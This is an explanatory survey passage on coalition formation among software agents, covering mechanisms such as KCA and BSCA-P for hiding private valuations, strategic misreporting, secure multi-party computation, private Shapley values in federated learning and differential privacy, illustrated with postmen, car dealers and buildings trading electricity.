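Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss the Clarke tax, which encourages honest voting by charging an agent when its vote changes a group's decision. The money has to leave the group, since otherwise agents might vote in ways meant to get it back. Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept that this wastes utility and call the waste the price of stability.

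For shared tasks, the same principle means that each agent should gain exactly what its presence adds to the total saving, v(N) − v(N without i). An agent that lies then can't improve its own result, but the gains don't add up to what the agents save:

| Encounter | Total saving | Gain each agent must receive | Total gains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three roads, two agents | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 short |
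| Trunk road, three postmen | 12 | 6 | 18 | 6 short |
| Three postmen with an empty core | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 left over |

In a concave domain, the agents never have anything left over, because each must receive as much as it would by joining last, which is the best place in the order. A sponsor would have to make up the shortfall, even though agents in these domains could otherwise divide their savings without help. The agents could cover it themselves with a fixed entry fee, but then an agent that expects to gain less than the fee would stay away. Manisterski and colleagues found the same conflict with agents who keep their costs private.

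Another option is to give up some efficiency. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study agents whose goals are public but who keep private how much those goals are worth to them. At a crossing, for example, each driver can tell from the other car's lane where it is going, but not how much getting there matters to its driver. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant mechanism for agents that declare this worth, and find the strict one more stable and the tolerant one more efficient.

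*Lying in negotiations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar position on bargaining in general. It argues that there is no principled way to get rid of liars when agents' true preferences are hidden, and suggests choosing the rule that best combines low returns to lying with high gains from trade. It also notes that people who bargain repeatedly can punish a liar later. Zlotkin and Rosenschein rule this out by treating every negotiation as isolated, but punishment may be the easiest remedy for postmen who meet every morning. They would soon notice if agent 1 always claimed to have letters for houses on all three roads when nobody at those houses was expecting any.

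## Can agents form a stable coalition while hiding their private figures?

Honest agents may also want to keep their figures private. Three car dealers might sell more by offering one another's cars, but none of them wants the others to know what he earns on his own. Cooperative game theory's rules for dividing a group's earnings seem to require the dealers to disclose this, because they take the value of every possible group as an input, including each dealer alone.

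In *On Safe Kernel Stable Coalition Forming among Agents* (2004), Blankenburg and Klusch examined which figures an agent can keep private without changing the result. Their agents earn money instead of saving effort, so an agent can have a value above zero on its own. An agent's worth in a coalition is what it earns there from its own customers, minus the cost of the work it does. The members' worths add up to the coalition's value. Side payments make up the difference between each agent's worth and the payoff it should get.

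### Merging coalitions round by round

Blankenburg and Klusch analysed KCA, a protocol that Klusch and Onn Shehory had published in 1996. It builds coalitions by mergers:

1. Each agent starts alone, as the leader of its own coalition. The agents exchange lists of their tasks, and each one announces which of the tasks it can do.
2. Each agent calculates its worth in every possible coalition and sends the figures to all the others. Everyone can now add up the value of every coalition.
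3. Each leader considers merging with each of the other coalitions. For each merger, it calculates a division in the kernel, where fellow members have equally strong threats to leave. If the division improves on the current payoffs, it proposes the merger.
4. Each leader accepts the best proposal it has received and tells the other leaders.
5. One accepted proposal takes effect. Mergers that both sides accepted come first, then those with the highest total payoff, and then those from the proposer with the most computing power.
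6. The member with the most computing power leads the new coalition, and the leaders return to step 3.

The protocol stops when nobody accepts a proposal, when all the agents are in one coalition, or when time runs out. If a leader loses its connection before then, its coalition's members stop receiving updates and may end up with payoffs that no longer match the coalitions other agents have formed.

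### Subtracting the stand-alone value

Blankenburg and Klusch prove that an agent can avoid full disclosure in step 2 by shifting all its figures by the same amount. If agent i subtracts a constant r from its worth in every coalition, including the one where it is alone, every coalition that contains i appears to be worth r less, and the others keep their values.

Take any division of the original values, and lower i's payoff by r. For a group R that contains i, the value and the members' payoffs have both fallen by r:

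(v(R) − r) − (the members' payoffs − r) = v(R) − the members' payoffs.

For a group that includes i, the group's value and its members' total payoff fall by the same amount. For a group without i, neither changes. Every excess therefore stays the same, and so does every agent's threat to leave. The kernel's exception for members who get only their stand-alone value also applies as before, because i's payoff and stand-alone value have fallen by the same amount. The new division is therefore in the kernel of the disguised game exactly when the old one was in the kernel of the original.

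Agent i loses nothing by this, because its side payment is its payoff minus its declared worth. Both are lower by r, so the side payment stays the same. The same mergers also go ahead, because each agent compares its own payoffs under different proposals, and r cancels out. If r is i's stand-alone value, i declares that it earns zero alone. The same reasoning applies to the core and the nucleolus, which depend only on excesses.

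For the three dealers, in thousands of euros, the figures are:

| | True values | After each dealer subtracts his own stand-alone value |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers 1, 2 and 3 alone | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| All three | 15 | 10.5 |
| Division in the kernel | 5, 4.25, 5.75 | 3, 2.75, 4.75 |

Adding back 2, 1.5 and 1 to the payoffs in the last column gives the same result as the true values.

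How well the disguise works depends on where the money comes from. Dealer 1 earns his 2 by selling a car that only his own customer wants. The car plays no part in any deal with the others, so they never learn that it exists.

Dealer 2 cannot hide his earnings as well. Alone, he earns 1.5 by selling one of his own cars to his customer. The same customer would pay 2 for one of dealer 3's cars, and dealer 2 has to tell dealer 3 this so that they can plan their joint sales. His true worth in that pair is 2, but he declares 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Dealer 3 can work out the difference of 1.5, so he knows that dealer 2 earns at least that much alone. Dealer 2 may earn more from other sales that dealer 3 doesn't know about.

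Blankenburg (2013), in *Coalition Formation among Rational Agents in Uncertain and Untrustworthy Environments*, shows that the design of the protocol matters too. Suppose agent 1 wants a service that is worth 3 to it. It can do the work itself at a cost of 2, while agent 2 can do it at a cost of 1. Agent 1's worth is therefore 1 alone and 3 with agent 2, but it understates both by 1 and declares 0 and 2. If the agents exchange only these totals, agent 2 learns that the service is worth at least 2 to agent 1, and nothing about what agent 1 earns alone. KCA also makes agents announce what each request is worth to them. Agent 2 would then compare the announced 3 with the declared 2 and discover the 1 that agent 1 had hidden.

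### Keeping back a single figure

Subtracting a constant is safe because all the agents still solve the same game, but withholding one figure is not safe. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 3 as a pair, agents 2 and 3 also earn 3, agents 1 and 3 earn 1, and every other group earns nothing. Agent 2 is in demand, so the kernel gives it 2.5 with either partner, and the partner gets 0.5.

If agent 1 is never told how much agents 2 and 3 would earn together, it has to guess. Suppose it guesses 2. It then offers agent 2 a payoff of 2, agent 2 accepts 2.5 from agent 3, and agent 1 gets nothing. If agent 1 guesses 3.5 instead, it offers agent 2 a payoff of 2.75 and keeps only 0.25. Agent 3 may well profit from the missing figure, because a low guess takes agent 1 out of the competition for agent 2.

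### A claim that nobody can check

An agent can also raise a figure. Suppose agents 1 and 2 earn 5 as a pair, agents 1 and 3 earn 1, agents 2 and 3 earn 2, and every other group earns nothing. Agents 1 and 2 pair up, and the kernel gives them 2 and 3. Agent 1 now exaggerates its worth in a pair with agent 3:

| Declared value of agents 1 and 3 | Pair that forms | Payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3 | What agent 1 really gains |
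|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 1 and 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 3.5, 1.5, 0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 4.5, 0, 1.5 | −0.5 |

The claim of 4 strengthens agent 1's threat to leave agent 2 for agent 3, so agent 2 receives less. Agent 1 gains half a unit for each unit it adds to the claim. But at a claim of 5, the invented partnership looks as good as the real one, and above 5, agent 1 may have to carry it out. In the last row, agent 1 has promised the pair 5 units that don't exist and must supply them itself, which turns its payoff of 4.5 into a loss.

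Below that point, nobody can detect the lie, because only agent 1 knows how much it values agent 3's services and the pair never forms, so the claim is never tested. A postman who invents a letter, by contrast, can be caught if someone asks him for it.

Blankenburg and Klusch argue that such fraud takes too much computing to be practical. The liar must wait for everyone else's figures before sending its own, then simulate the whole protocol for each coalition whose value it might inflate. The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a long delay may look suspicious. This should deter agents in large groups, but with three agents the liar has only a few coalitions to simulate.

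### Making everyone declare at the same time

A liar gains its advantage by declaring last. In *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation*, Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues (2005) remove this advantage with an exchange much like Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1994 protocol, except that the agents encrypt their figures instead of joining orders. An agent releases its key only after all the others have confirmed that they have every encrypted message. Without these confirmations, an agent could send its encrypted figures to some partners but withhold them from another until it had read that partner's figures.

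The original design encrypts with DES, an old standard with keys so short that a computer can try them all. An agent that did so in time could again declare last, knowing what the others had declared. Blankenburg's 2013 thesis acknowledges DES's weaknesses and notes that any other encryption method can replace it.

The protocol stops last-minute lies, but its encryption hides the figures only until the keys are released. After that, every agent knows every other agent's valuations and costs.

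Blankenburg and colleagues describe the result as near incentive compatibility. Profitable lies may exist, but an agent that doesn't know the others' figures can't identify them. However, they designed the protocol for repeated use, and every round publishes everyone's figures, which weakens the argument. In the example of the inflated claim, agent 1 needs to know only that it can earn about 5 with agent 2, and it could learn that from the previous round. The thesis states more cautiously that an agent with no prior knowledge can't find a lie that is certain to be profitable. How much knowledge it would need remains an open question.

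The protocol also covers payments after the agents agree. Suppose agent 1 should receive 3, agent 2 should pay 1 and agent 3 should pay 2. Agent 3 first sends agent 2 a locked payment of 2, which agent 2 can inspect but not spend. Agent 2 then pays agent 1 the whole 3. When agent 1 confirms this, agent 3 releases the key, so agent 2 has paid a net 1. If agent 2 pays too little, agent 3 keeps the key and agent 2 loses whatever it has paid. Agent 3 gains nothing by keeping the key without cause, provided it can't take the locked money back. In longer chains, each middle agent also pays before it is paid, and the next agent deducts a fine if the middle agent paid too little.

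All this happens before anyone does any work, so an agent could take the money and do a poor job. To discourage this, the agents rate one another's reliability after each round and discount the value of a promised service by the provider's rating. In a simulation with six agents, coalitions of at most three and 200 successive games, the agents settled on the best coalition structure after about 167 games. Their payoffs took about 200 games to match their true reliability.

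### Telling others only what changes

*BSCA-P* (Blankenburg and Klusch, 2005) proposes a protocol that reveals much less. Its agents offer and request web services, which are computations that one program carries out for another over the internet. Everyone knows which services each agent offers and what they cost to run, but each agent keeps private how much it values the services it requests.

BSCA-P gives up the kernel for a simpler division, the bilateral Shapley value. When two coalitions merge, the rule treats them as two players. Each keeps its own value and gets half of the extra value that the merger creates:

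payoff of C₁ = v(C₁) + ½ × [v(C₁ ∪ C₂) − v(C₁) − v(C₂)].

If C₁ came from an earlier merger, the two sides of that merger split its half of the extra value evenly, and so on down to single agents. The mergers form a tree, and an agent d levels below the latest merger gets 1/2ᵈ of the extra value.

The extra value is also the sum of the changes in all the members' worths. Two coalitions can therefore find it by exchanging only these changes, and neither learns what the other was worth before. A similar shortcut gives the side payments. An agent's payment is its payoff minus its worth, and its payoff has just risen by its share of the extra value, so

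new payment = old payment + (extra value ÷ 2ᵈ) − (change in the agent's worth).

A positive result means that the agent receives money. Each round of the protocol then has four steps:

1. For every other coalition, each agent decides which of its services it would use and works out how its own worth would change.
2. It passes the change to the representative of the smallest group it belongs to. The representative adds up the group's changes and passes the total to the next larger group, until one agent has the total for the whole coalition.
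3. The representatives of each two coalitions exchange totals. The sum is the extra value of a merger.
4. Each representative proposes a merger to the coalition with which it would create the most extra value, and moves on to the next best if the other side prefers someone else. Where two proposals match, the coalitions merge, and their members update their payments.

When the mergers end, payments pass along the tree in the same way, with each representative paying only the groups directly above and below its own. The work grows only polynomially with the number of agents, unlike the full kernel calculation.

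### A three-agent example

Blankenburg and Klusch work through a case with three agents and four services, here called W, X, Y and Z:

| Agent | Offers, with the cost | Requests, with the private value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W (1), Y (2) | X (2), Y (3) |
| 2 | X (1) | Z (2) |
| 3 | Z (1) | W (3) |

Alone, agent 1 runs Y for itself and earns 3 − 2 = 1, while the others earn nothing. If agents 1 and 2 merge first, agent 1 gains the use of X, worth 2, and agent 2 bears the cost of 1. The merger adds 2 − 1 = 1 in value, which they split equally.

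When agent 3 joins, agent 1 has to run W for agent 3, agent 2 gains the use of Z, and agent 3 gets W but has to run Z. Their worths change by −1, +2 and +2 respectively, so the extra value is 3. Agent 3 gets half of it, 1.5, and each of the others gets a quarter, 0.75.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change when 1 and 2 merge | +2 | −1 | – |
| Payment after that merger | −1.5 | +1.5 | – |
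| Change when 3 joins | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Final payment | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Final worth | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

This division is in the core. Agents 1 and 2 together receive 3.5 but could earn only 2 as a pair. Agents 1 and 3 receive 3.75 but could earn only 3, and agents 2 and 3 receive 2.75 but could earn only 1. Each agent also receives more than it could earn alone.

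The protocol would instead have merged agents 1 and 3 first, because together they create an extra value of 2, more than either could with agent 2. The payoffs are then 2.5, 1 and 1.5, which are also in the core and here equal the ordinary Shapley value.

### Hiding who asks for a service

Exchanging only the changes still reveals something about the agents' requests. If a coalition's total change is positive, one of its members must want a service from the other side or expect the other side to take over some of its work. In the example, agent 2 offers only X, so when agent 1's worth rises by 2, agent 2 knows that agent 1 wants X and values it at 2. In *BSCA-P*, an extended version, Blankenburg and Klusch (2006) concede that an agent can't hide from its first partner that it has requested something and can only trust the partner to keep quiet.

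In larger coalitions, agents can at least make it harder to tell who sent a request. BSCA-P does this with onion routing, in which a message travels through other agents inside several layers of encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with an agent's public key, but only that agent can decrypt it, using its private key. Suppose agent 2 wants to send a request to agent 3 by way of agent 1. It encrypts the request with agent 3's public key, adds agent 3's address, and encrypts the result with agent 1's public key. Agent 1 decrypts the outer layer and finds the address and a message it can't read. Agent 3 reads the request but can't tell whether agent 1 wrote it or only forwarded it.

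Two numbers measure how much this hides. Agent anonymity is the size of the requesting agent's coalition, because outsiders know only that one of its members sent the request. Service anonymity is the number of different services that the other coalition offers, because the requester's own partners know only that it wants one of them. Each agent can set a minimum for both, and it doesn't make a request that falls below either one.

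These minimums can cost the agents money, because an agent may have to pass up a profitable service. They can also stop the protocol in the opening round, when every agent is alone and so has an agent anonymity of 1. If all the agents insisted on at least 2, none could request anything and no merger would create any value.

Counting the possible services can also overstate the protection. In the 2006 example, agents 1 and 3 have formed a pair and consider merging with agent 2, who offers one service that costs 1 and another that costs 2. Agent 1 would gain 2 from the merger, and agent 3 is not supposed to know which service agent 1 wants. But a service that costs 2 and is worth 2 to agent 1 creates no profit. Agent 3 can therefore guess that agent 1 wants the cheaper one, unless agent 1 would also be doing work for agent 2.

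### What BSCA-P leaves exposed

Some information stays open to everyone, and some stays open to particular partners:

- Every agent's services and their costs are public from the beginning.
- An agent's first partner can see its exact side payment and every later change in its worth. The thesis adds that if the agent uses the partner's services, the partner can also work out a minimum for the agent's total worth.
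- Blankenburg and Klusch leave out eavesdroppers and traffic analysis, which means working out who is talking to whom from the timing and size of messages. Someone who watches the whole network might match a message entering an agent with one leaving it.

In the example, agent 2 doesn't know agent 1's payoff, because it sees agent 1's payment and its changes of +2 and −1 but not the 1 that agent 1 earns alone. Agent 3 sees even less. It learns that the worth of the other two would rise by 1 in total, but not that this consists of −1 and +2.

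BSCA-P has no defence against false figures, and its privacy makes them harder to catch. Suppose merging with agent 2 raises agent 1's worth by 2, but agent 1 reports 1.5. The extra value then appears to be 0.5, so agent 1 pays agent 2 only 1.25 instead of 1.5. When agent 3 joins, agent 1 reports honestly but keeps the 0.25 it saved, ending with 2.5 instead of 2.25. It could understate its gain further, as long as the merger still seemed worthwhile. Agent 2 knows what X costs to run but not what it is worth to agent 1, so it can't object.

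Agents may also gain by joining late. Agent 1 gets 2.25 if it merges with agent 2 first, but 2.5 if agents 2 and 3 merge first and it joins last. An agent could delay joining by demanding more anonymity than it needs, which keeps it out of small coalitions. Blankenburg acknowledges in the thesis that an agent can end up better off this way.

### How stable is the result?

The bilateral Shapley value gives a weaker stability guarantee than the core. If each merger creates extra value, both sides gain from it and no agent ends up with less than it could earn alone. But a group that cuts across the tree of mergers may still be able to earn more by leaving.

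The difference is visible on the map with three lanes to a farm, where the only stable division gives the farm's postman the whole saving of 4 and the three house postmen nothing.

If the postmen merge as BSCA-P prescribes, the farm's postman and the first house postman save 2 units and take 1 each. The second house postman adds another 2 units, keeps 1 and leaves ½ for each of the other two. The third adds nothing and gets nothing. The farm's postman then has 1½, and the house postmen have 1½, 1 and 0. Together, the farm's postman and the second and third house postmen have 2½, but they could save 4 without the first house postman.

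Hiding the coalition values may prolong a division that some agents would do better to leave, because agents who don't know what another group could earn can't easily tell. The division would last only until the agents started telling each other what they know.

### Sharing only a plan

Agents can also reveal less by only roughly estimating what a merger would save. *Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (Rickard, Falugi and Kerrigan, 2026) applies this idea to buildings that generate electricity, store it in batteries and trade with the grid. The grid charges more for electricity than it pays, so a building that is selling and one that is buying at the same time can both do better by trading with each other. Earlier methods found the best partners by making every building share its consumption, generation and battery data, from which outsiders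 can infer a household's habits.

In the limited-information method, each building first plans its day alone and shares only how much it intends to buy from or sell to the grid at each moment. Suppose that in one quarter of an hour, one building plans to sell 3 units at 10 cents each and another plans to buy 2 units at 30 cents each. If they trade 2 units directly, together they save 2 × (30 − 10) = 40 cents. The pair can certainly save the total of these amounts over the day, because neither has to change its plan. They may save more by adjusting when they charge their batteries.

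Coalitions merge if the estimated saving is positive, starting with the largest. Once a coalition forms, its members improve their joint plan through a coordinator. Each building repeatedly solves its own planning problem and shares only the trades it proposes to make within the group, and the coordinator adjusts these proposals until they balance.

Rickard and colleagues tested the method on recorded data, with coalitions of up to seven buildings in the one-day plans and up to six when the buildings replanned every quarter of an hour. The table gives the average cost per building in euros:

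| | 70 buildings, one plan for the day | 8 buildings, one plan for the day | 10 buildings, replanning | Computing time for the 10 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 239 | 454 | 496 | 17 seconds |
| Mergers with limited information | 232 | 430 | 489 | 68 minutes |
| Mergers with full information | 157 | 431 | 478 | 17.6 hours |
| All buildings in one group | 101 | 430 | 475 | 14.1 hours |

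With eight buildings, the method matched the best possible coalitions, so keeping the figures private did not reduce the savings. With ten, it achieved about two fifths of the full-information saving in a sixteenth of the time. With 70, it saved 7 euros per building, compared with 82 under full information. The method's estimate counts only trades that the buildings' separate plans already allow, so it misses buildings that would have to rearrange their battery use to help each other.

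Rickard and colleagues prove that coalitions never raise the total cost. When the buildings replan, they dissolve any coalition that would cost more than having its members act separately. In that case, the guarantee assumes that the buildings know their current consumption and generation exactly.

The guarantee doesn't cover individual buildings. The method treats electricity traded inside a coalition as free, so in the example above the seller would give away 2 units that the grid would have bought for 20 cents in total, and the buyer would save 60. The buyer could easily compensate the seller, but the method has no rule for this, so the seller would do better alone. The buildings would need another way to set prices, such as the bilateral Shapley value, which would leave each of them 20 cents better off.

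The planned trades are themselves private. A building that suddenly plans to buy almost nothing for a week is probably empty, and when coalitions re-form every 15 minutes, each building shares a new plan each time. Rickard and colleagues leave formal privacy guarantees to future work. Secure multi-party computation lets agents compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, so it could in principle find the same savings without revealing the plans.

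## What do secure computation and enforceable contracts add?

Secure multi-party computation hides more than BSCA-P, because the agents learn only the agreed result, such as a total or a Shapley value. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives two goals for such a protocol. Input privacy means nobody learns more about an agent's input than the result implies. Correctness means honest agents either get the right result or notice an error and stop.

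### Adding three costs in secret

The postmen on the ring road can find the total of their stand-alone costs, 8, 8 and 4, without showing one another the figures. They can use additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. In all their sums, the postmen keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Postman A picks 35 and 90 at random and makes the third piece 85, because 35 + 90 + 85 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 8. He keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others, who do the same with their own costs.

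| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost | 35 | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| B's cost | 60 | 12 | 37 | 8 |
| C's cost | 71 | 5 | 29 | 4 |
| Remainder of the column's sum | 65 | 6 | 50 | 20 |

Each postman adds up his own column and announces the remainder. The three announcements together give the total, 20. The only pieces postman A has seen from the others are 60 from B and 71 from C, and each could have been any number from 0 to 100, however far B and C actually walk. A can work out from the total that B and C walk 12 units combined, but he could do that however the total was computed.

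Homomorphic encryption does the same job by allowing arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2019) uses the Paillier cipher, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. Postman C could publish a public key. A encrypts his 8 with it and sends the result to B, who multiplies it by his own encrypted 8 and passes the product to C. C decrypts it, gets 16 and adds his 4. This hides A's number from C as long as B doesn't send C the encrypted number he received from A, which C could decrypt.

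### From a sum to a coalition's value

To find a coalition's value, the agents also need the cost of the pooled tasks. Computing this cost is much harder than adding up their stand-alone costs, because they must find the shortest round trip through a set of addresses that no agent is allowed to see in full.

In the fax domain, the offices only have to find out in secret, for each city on a public list, whether any of them has a fax to send there, so no search is needed. A route planner does have to search, and it saves most of its time by dropping partial plans that already cost too much, which requires comparing costs.

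Tassa and colleagues built a search of this kind, PC-SyncBB, for problems in which each agent chooses an option and each pair of agents has a cost that depends on their two choices. The agents extend a joint plan one choice at a time and hold its cost as random pieces. After each extension, they securely compare the plan's cost with that of the best complete plan found so far. Each comparison requires the agents to exchange messages, whereas an ordinary computer compares two numbers in one instruction. PC-SyncBB's privacy holds if all the agents follow the rules and fewer than half pool what they see.

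The agents can still tell when the search backtracks. Each one tries its options in a secret random order, which makes it harder for the others to tell which option failed. To hide the search completely, the agents would have to take the same steps whatever the data. Ten addresses allow about 1.8 million different routes, and a program that hides which routes it skips must take as many steps as if it had checked them all. Dynamic programming always takes the same steps and needs far fewer, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of addresses.

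Once the agents hold the coalition values in pieces, the Shapley value is easy. For postman A on the ring road, the formula is

u_A = [v(AB) + v(AC)] ÷ 6 + [v(N) − v(BC)] ÷ 3 = 12/6 + 8/3 = 4⅔.

The weights are public, so each postman can apply them to his own pieces without sending any messages. The others then send A their pieces of his result, and nobody else learns it. Almost all the work is in computing the coalition values, so large groups have another reason to average over a sample of joining orders.

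A core test also needs the value of every group, and must securely compare it with what the group's members receive. Even if the agents revealed only a yes or a no, anyone who could repeat the test with slightly different divisions could narrow down a group's value, so the agents would have to limit the number of tests.

### Secure Shapley values for joint machine learning

Researchers have built such systems mainly for joint machine learning, where nobody has to search for a joint plan. In federated learning, several organisations train one model by sending a server model updates instead of their data. A coalition's value is the accuracy of the model its members' updates produce. The server can make that model by averaging the updates, which is a sum, so testing the model takes most of the computation.

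*Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) presents two protocols for groups, such as hospitals, that train a diagnostic model together and want to reward whoever contributes most. The first, HESV, uses one server and encrypts both the models and the test data. The second, SecSV, encrypts the models but splits the test data into random pieces held by two servers. This avoids multiplying one encrypted number by another, which is very slow. SecSV can also skip testing a combined model on an example that two models that make it up both got right. This never causes errors for simple linear models, and it rarely did for the neural networks in the experiments.

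With five organisations and ten rounds of training, the protocols had to test 310 models. The times below are totals.

| Model | Unprotected | HESV | SecSV | SecSV with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classifier | 2.6 minutes | 73 minutes | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 3.6 minutes | 49 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 17 minutes | 76 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
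| RNA targets | 2.4 hours | 114 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |

SecSV was faster than the unprotected calculation on the bank data, so that baseline could probably have been faster. The combined error in the five contributions stayed below 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy in a single round.

These protocols need a good deal of trust. Zheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the rules and nobody colludes. All the organisations share one decryption key, so a server that colluded with just one of them could read everybody's models. SecSV's two servers could also combine their pieces to recover the test data.

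Tian and colleagues studied a market in which a buyer wants to know what each seller's data is worth before paying, but would have no reason to buy the data after seeing it. Training a model on every combination of datasets inside a secure computation would be far too slow, so they predicted the results instead. Each seller hands over a small sample, and the buyer uses the samples to train a model that predicts how accurate a model trained on a given dataset would be. Only this predictor runs inside the secure computation. In their tests, samples of about 5% of the data were enough.

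Valuing 2,000 images per seller still took up to 5 hours when the parties were in the same country and up to 16 hours across borders. These times cover only the online phase, not the preparation that the parties can do beforehand. When Tian and colleagues added more noise to some sellers' data than to others', the correlation between the noise ranking and the value ranking was above 0.5 in every setting. That is enough to spot bad data but rather imprecise for setting prices.

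Later systems also avoid the full Shapley calculation. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) estimates Shapley values from merged models. It leaves out any model built from a single seller's data, because the buyer would otherwise see that seller's contribution, and a theorem bounds the error from omitting these models. *ZK-Value* (2026) values data by how close each example lies to the buyer's test cases, which requires only a sorted list for each test case and no retraining.

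### Hidden inputs, correct results and true inputs

In the secure sum, the pieces keep the inputs hidden but don't guarantee a correct result. Postman C could announce 46 instead of 50. The total would then be 16, and nobody would notice.

Protocols with malicious security guard against this, for example by attaching a tag to every shared number so that an altered piece fails a check. Tian and colleagues use such a protocol. Many protocols with lower overhead need an honest majority, and *PrivaDE* (2025) points out that these don't help when there are only two parties. *SecDVA* (2026) is a framework that lets several parties value data with malicious security. Even in these protocols, an agent can usually quit as soon as it has seen the result, for the same reason that agents can't always toss a fair coin.

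Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince others that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the inputs. *ZK-Value* uses them so that sellers needn't trust whoever calculates the values.

Neither method ensures that the inputs are true. Postman A can split a false cost of 5 into random pieces as easily as his real cost of 8, and the protocol will then compute the total from the false number. Decoy letters would still work, and they would be harder to spot because the other postmen no longer see the list. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) deals with the corresponding problem in joint training, where a participant gets its data valued too highly.

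Hiding the inputs can even force agents to trust one another's reports. In many federated systems the server sees only the sum of all the updates, computed with a secure sum much like the postmen's, so it can't test the model of any smaller group. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) note that each participant can still test two more models, one with only its own update and one with everyone else's. They propose a score called Fair-Private, which averages what a participant adds to the empty group and what it adds to all the others, then scales the scores so that they add up to the full group's value.

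On the ring road, postman A adds nothing to the empty group and 8 to the group of the other two, an average of 4. B also averages 4, and C averages 2. Scaling these averages to sum to the total of 12 gives 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4, close to the Shapley values of 4⅔, 4⅔ and 2⅔. But each participant calculates its own score, so it can report a higher one.

The second score, Everybody-Else, combines reports from every participant except the one being scored. Each participant reports how much the full group improves on its own model, and how much the group without it achieves. Nobody can raise its own score directly, but the scores are closer together than they should be. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example with three participants whose Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2. Everybody-Else gives them ¾, 1 and 1¼, so the one that contributed nothing gets a quarter of the total.

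With nine participants, both scores ranked the participants much as the exact Shapley value did, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 across four image datasets. Measuring only what each participant adds to all the others gave correlations of 0.48 to 0.75. Each participant tests only a few models, while computing the exact value would require testing 512.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that participants don't collude, but even a participant acting alone can lower its rivals' scores by understating what it reports. In a test with six participants, one participant's reports made up as much as 31% of another's score. Using the median of the reports instead of the average would limit the damage.

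### What the result gives away

A perfectly secret calculation still has to tell each agent its payoff. When two agents split their saving equally, as the Shapley value requires, A's payoff is

u_A = (c_A + c_B − J) ÷ 2,

where J is the cost of the pooled tasks. Agent A knows c_A and u_A, so it can work out c_B − J = 2u_A − c_A.

Suppose postmen A and C form a pair on the ring road. A would walk 8 units alone and learns that his payoff is 2, so C's cost is 4 less than the joint cost. No round on this road is longer than 8 units, and the joint round can't be shorter than A's own, so the joint cost must be 8 and C's cost 4. Only five of the 127 possible sacks of letters for the seven addresses have a cost of 4. A has therefore learned most of what C wanted to hide, even though the secure protocol worked as intended. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that no system can keep everything private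 when the Shapley values carry information about the data.

The all-or-nothing deal reveals even more, since whoever carries out the pooled tasks sees them all. Under the deal between A and C, A does all the work with probability 3/4, in which case C must hand over his letters. The agents can at least wait until after the draw and show their tasks only to the agent it picks. Envelopes also hide the letters from the postman, though not the addresses. A program that runs another's database queries, however, would usually see both the question and the answer.

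Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal by adding random noise to it. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one agent's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The usual noise has an average size of

(the most that one agent's data can change the result) ÷ ε.

Adding noise works poorly for two postmen on the ring road. Postman A's payoff is 0 if the other has no letters and 4 if the other also needs the whole circle, so the noise has to hide a difference of 4. With ε = 1, the size of the noise averages 4 units, as much as A could gain. With ε = 10, it averages 0.4, but the probability of a given noisy payoff may then differ by a factor of about 22,000 depending on the other's letters, which is hardly any protection. Noisy payoffs also stop adding up to the total saving, so someone has to cover the difference.

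The method works better when there are thousands of contributors and each matters little. Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, assume that adding a data point to a group of k points changes the model's performance by at most a constant divided by k. Large groups are then of little use for estimating a point's value, so their method samples small groups often and large ones rarely. Each value therefore depends on only a small fraction of the other data, and less noise is needed to protect that data. In experiments, the noisy values only approximately preserved the ranking of the data points.

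Not every learning method satisfies that assumption. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the usual way of calculating Shapley values for data. Each data point takes part in half of all possible training sets, so the noise must be large enough to cover the worst case, and it hides the small differences that a fine-grained valuation depends on.

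### Holding the chosen agent to the deal

Secrecy doesn't give an agent a reason to do the work, so the agent that the lottery picks may still walk away.

The agents could each pay a deposit before the draw and lose it if they don't do the work. On the ring road, postman C would gain 4 units by leaving, so a deposit worth a little more than 4 would keep him from leaving. A deposit of 8 would also pay someone else to walk the whole round. A deposit tailored to what each agent could gain by leaving would reveal its stand-alone cost, so a flat deposit of 8 is better here. But the lottery was meant for agents who can't pay one another, and a deposit needs a currency that they all value.

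Somebody also has to hold the deposits, and a smart contract can do this without a trusted banker. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it releases money under fixed rules. It can check a signature, a deadline or a mathematical proof, but it can't detect whether a postman has delivered a letter, so the postmen would need something like signed receipts from the people on the route.

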